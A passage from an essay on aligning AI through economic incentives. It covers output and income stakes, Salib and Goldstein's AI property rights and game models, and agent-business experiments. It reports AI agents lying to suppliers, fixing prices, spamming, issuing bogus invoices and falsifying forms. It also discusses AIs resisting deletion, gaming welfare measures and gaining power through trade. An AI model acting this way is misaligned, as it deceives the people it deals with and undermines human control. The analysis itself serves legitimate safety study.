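| Total output | Building whatever produces the most, whoever receives it | Making machines sell each other things that nobody uses |
| People's income after tax | Cutting taxes and passing machine earnings to people | Reporting higher prices as higher incomes |
| Measured wellbeing | Treating pain and allowing people more free time | Changing people's answers, or choosing whom to ask |

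Olson's bandit ordinarily takes a share of total output. An AI with the same stake would have no reason to prefer a clinic to a machine that adds as much to output. Human rulers already exaggerate output figures. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), Luis Martínez compared official statistics with satellite images of lights at night and estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 percent.

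A small fixed share of what people keep after tax, with nothing from the tax itself, would be a much better stake. An AI with this stake would choose the same policy as the better government in the earlier worked example, which left people with more than three times as much as the autocrat did. The incentive could also remain after demand for human work ends. Suppose machines earn 900 and the AI gets 1 percent of people's income. It gains 9 by passing all the machine earnings to people, even if they no longer produce anything.

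But if the AI could spend the 900 on its own goals, it wouldn't give up the money to receive 9. The arrangement works only if the AI has no other use for the machines' earnings, or no way to keep them. The AI must also be unable to raise its share of people's income, since a growing share would be another tax.

Income also doesn't fully measure how well people live. An extra million dollars for one landowner counts as much as $1,000 for each of a thousand families. A shorter working week counts as a loss. An AI rewarded for average income would gain by discouraging births among the poor, and one rewarded for total income could gain by increasing the population even while everyone became poorer.

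Measures of wellbeing cover more of what matters. Many surveys ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, and an AI with a stake in the answers would have a reason to treat retired miners for pain. It would also have a reason to persuade them to expect less, sedate them or leave them out of the survey. A ruler who controls the measurement can also suppress bad results and punish the people who produced them. The Soviet census of 1937 counted several million fewer people than Stalin's government had expected, partly because of the famine. The government withheld the results, arrested the officials in charge and executed some of them.

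Rewarding people on even an accurate measure can do harm if the measure is incomplete. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). Suppose a teacher works 40 hours a week and divides them between skills that a test measures and curiosity, which it doesn't. Pupils need both, and their benefit is the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other. On a fixed salary, the teacher is willing to spend 20 hours on each, and the benefit is 400. If the school pays a bonus for test scores, however small, every hour spent on curiosity costs the teacher money. A teacher who cares only about pay spends all 40 hours on the test, and the benefit is zero.

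Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better to pay a fixed salary than to reward only what it can measure. Much of what makes a life good, such as friendship or having a say in one's own future, is hard to measure. Strongly rewarding an AI for raising people's health scores would therefore encourage it to sacrifice these things whenever that raised the scores. But a fixed salary works only if employees will do a reasonable job without a bonus, and an AI that didn't care about people would have no reason to do anything for them if its reward were fixed.

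They also suggest giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different workers. People could let AI systems manage vaccine supplies, where results are easy to check, and keep schools and courts for themselves. This would help with AI systems with limited authority, but a delegate would make the decisions about schools and courts too.

### Property and contracts for AI

Salib and Goldstein propose an approach that doesn't require anyone to measure human welfare. They would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI would then acquire a stake by trading. It might develop a vaccine in return for computing power, which it could use however it liked.

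They argue that current law pushes people and capable AIs toward conflict. A company owns its AI and may delete or reprogram it at any time. If the AI shares 40 percent of the company's goals, the company would rather replace it with one that shares 80 percent. The AI can foresee this, so it has a reason to resist. The threat of punishment does little to deter an AI that already expects deletion, because it has almost nothing left to lose. If it owned property, it could at least lose that in a lawsuit.

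In their model, each side can attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had.

A contract not to attack would be useless, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. But a court could enforce contracts for small trades. Suppose each trade brings each side 3, and the court penalizes anyone who cheats. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. Attacking would end the trade, so both sides have a reason to keep the peace.

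Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting in this calculation and suggest that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. This is too optimistic, because with a discount factor δ between trades, even endless trade is worth only 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If δ is 0.999, all future trades together are worth 3,000, so no number of them would be enough. The condition is much easier to meet if many trades happen at once: with a thousand trades in each period, δ only has to be above 0.4. As in Thompson's model, the result depends on how patient the AI is and how much it could seize.

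Trade also doesn't remove the danger that fear will lead to conflict. If one side expects an attack, it still does better by attacking too, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Contract rights make peace possible in this model, but each side still has to trust the other not to attack.

Evidence from human societies gives the argument some support. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis given a chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these groups had similar abilities and would have suffered in any fighting.

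Salib and Goldstein also point out that almost every country already gives these rights to corporations, which are not human and pursue their own goals. The East India Company had such rights. It traded in India for about a century and a half until it was strong enough to tax Bengal, and then it used the tax revenue to buy goods there.

Trade could also make AIs dominant without violence. Suppose AIs own 1 percent of the world's wealth and it grows by 10 percent a year because they reinvest everything, while people's wealth grows by 3 percent. After about 70 years, AIs would own half of all wealth. People would be nearly eight times as rich as before, so they might not object until AIs could outspend them on lobbying and security. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* makes an economic case for the same rights, suggesting that AI workers could speed up progress as much as a new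 Industrial Revolution. Faster growth could make people even richer, but it wouldn't ensure that they kept control.

Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their abilities secret, because each could upset the balance of power. They accept that their proposal would fail once AIs had bought the resources they wanted and no longer valued human work. To delay this, they suggest, among other measures, a system that would automatically destroy resources the AIs wanted if the AIs ever took over. But a sufficiently capable AI could disable the system, and the system would not discourage slow neglect.

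Their proposal is most convincing for the period before an AI becomes a delegate, while courts can still enforce contracts against it. Unlike a share of output, owning property under the same laws as people would expose an AI to the same bad laws. In Portugal, the Inquisition confiscated the wealth of merchants it accused of secretly practicing Judaism, and foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant because they might never recover their money. An AI that depended on a country's courts would have a similar reason to want them to be fair, at least until it could write separate rules for itself.

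### AI agents that people told to make money

Researchers have begun to test how AI systems instructed to make a profit treat people. In the best-known test, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. In a related test, *Vending-Bench Arena*, several models run competing machines at the same location.

In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compared three new models with earlier ones. Each model started with $500. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure available or had clearly invented the false one.

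| Model | Average final balance | How it behaved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price-fixing in all six of its games against rivals |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Never took part in price-fixing, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

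In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying a supplier $1.35 for a soda. When the supplier refused to give it a discount, it told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched the invented price.

In one set of games, Opus 5 also broke 11 agreements with its competitors, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3 (Vending Times, 2026). An earlier model, Fable 5, planned to sell supplies to a competitor so that it could dictate his prices, which it described as "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain" (Andon Labs, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*). Salib and Goldstein's proposal carries the same danger on a larger scale, because an AI could use trade to gain control.

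Profit didn't require this behavior, since GPT-6 Astra earned the most without lying. But *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* describes a model that behaved better than earlier Claude models and performed worse. All the models had the same financial goal, so the differences in how they treated people must have come largely from their training and abilities.

These tests provide little evidence about how an AI with an encompassing interest would behave. A vending machine takes a tiny part of its customers' incomes, so its operator is closer to Olson's lobby than to his stationary bandit. The score also excludes everything after the last day of the year, so a model has no financial reason to keep its customers' trust beyond then. A stake in the customers' whole incomes might have produced better behavior. A model may also realize that nobody gets hurt in a simulation.

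Experiments in the real world avoid that last problem. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models $300 and an unlocked computer for 72 hours and told it to make as much money as possible. Email providers blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too many messages, so it switched to invoicing strangers, billing them more than $12,000 for work it had never done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. Bottleneck Labs immediately canceled the invoices, and none of the seven businesses earned anything.

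Newer models behaved better under stricter rules. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent their own businesses and compete to make a real profit. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on November 30, 2026, with $1,000 per business. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds.

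All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, because it spent little and sold nothing. It turned away customers it could have served. Gemini 4 Neon promised customers things it didn't have yet and twice entered false birth dates on forms. Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false birth date, and it made 11 of the 12 sales. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the rules and how much from the models.

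Losing money may make an agent behave worse. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) simulated companies run by AI agents, many of which went bankrupt. They found that pressure to recover losses could change which tools an agent chose, and that its available choices were often harmful, such as illegal activity on the dark web. A stake that protected people in good years might therefore be least reliable in a crisis, as with Olson's insecure rulers.

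### An AI that cares about people

Some researchers think no incentive can replace an AI's caring about people for their own sake. In August 2025, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton suggested giving AI systems something like a mother's instincts. He said the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother.

An AI that cared about people would have less reason to falsify measures of their welfare, just as a parent who wants a sick child to recover has no reason to tamper with the thermometer. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed building machines that aim only to satisfy people's preferences but start out unsure what those are. Such a machine would treat a survey as evidence about what people want, so it would have no reason to falsify the answers and would have a reason to let people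 correct it. But it might become confident about people's preferences too soon, or learn some people's preferences much better than others'.

The earlier illustration gives an idea of how much care would be enough. If the AI values a dollar in people's hands at w times a dollar of its own, it chooses a tax rate of (1 − 2w)/(2(1 − w)), the same formula as for Olson's majority, with w in place of F. If w is one-third, it takes 25 percent, and if w is one-half, it takes nothing. The AI's restraint, unlike the majority's, doesn't depend on where it earns its income. But slight care has little effect, since the AI still takes about 44 percent if w is one-tenth.

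A stake in people's income could make up for some of an AI's lack of care for them. Suppose that the AI collects 40 from people in each period and they keep 60, but machines could bring it 50 if it replaced them. Let w be the weight the AI gives to a unit of people's income relative to a unit of its own. It spares them if 40 + 60w is more than 50, so w has to be more than one-sixth. If it collected nothing from them and they still kept 60, w would have to be more than five-sixths. The stake helps much less once machines become far more productive. If machines could bring in 4,000, w would have to be above 66 with the stake and about 67 without it. People would then be safe only if the AI cared about them far more than about its own income.

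Incentives might also weaken concern for others. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied day care centers in Haifa, Israel. When several of the centers introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late, the number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centers dropped the fine. The parents seem to have started treating lateness as something they could buy. It is an open question whether training an AI to value revenue would affect its concern for people in this way.

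A stake would also make it harder to tell whether an AI cared about people. As long as people were profitable, an indifferent AI would vaccinate them and keep the peace just as a caring one would. To tell the two apart, developers would need to see how the AI treated people whose welfare brought it nothing, such as the retired miners, and to do so while they could still take away its power.
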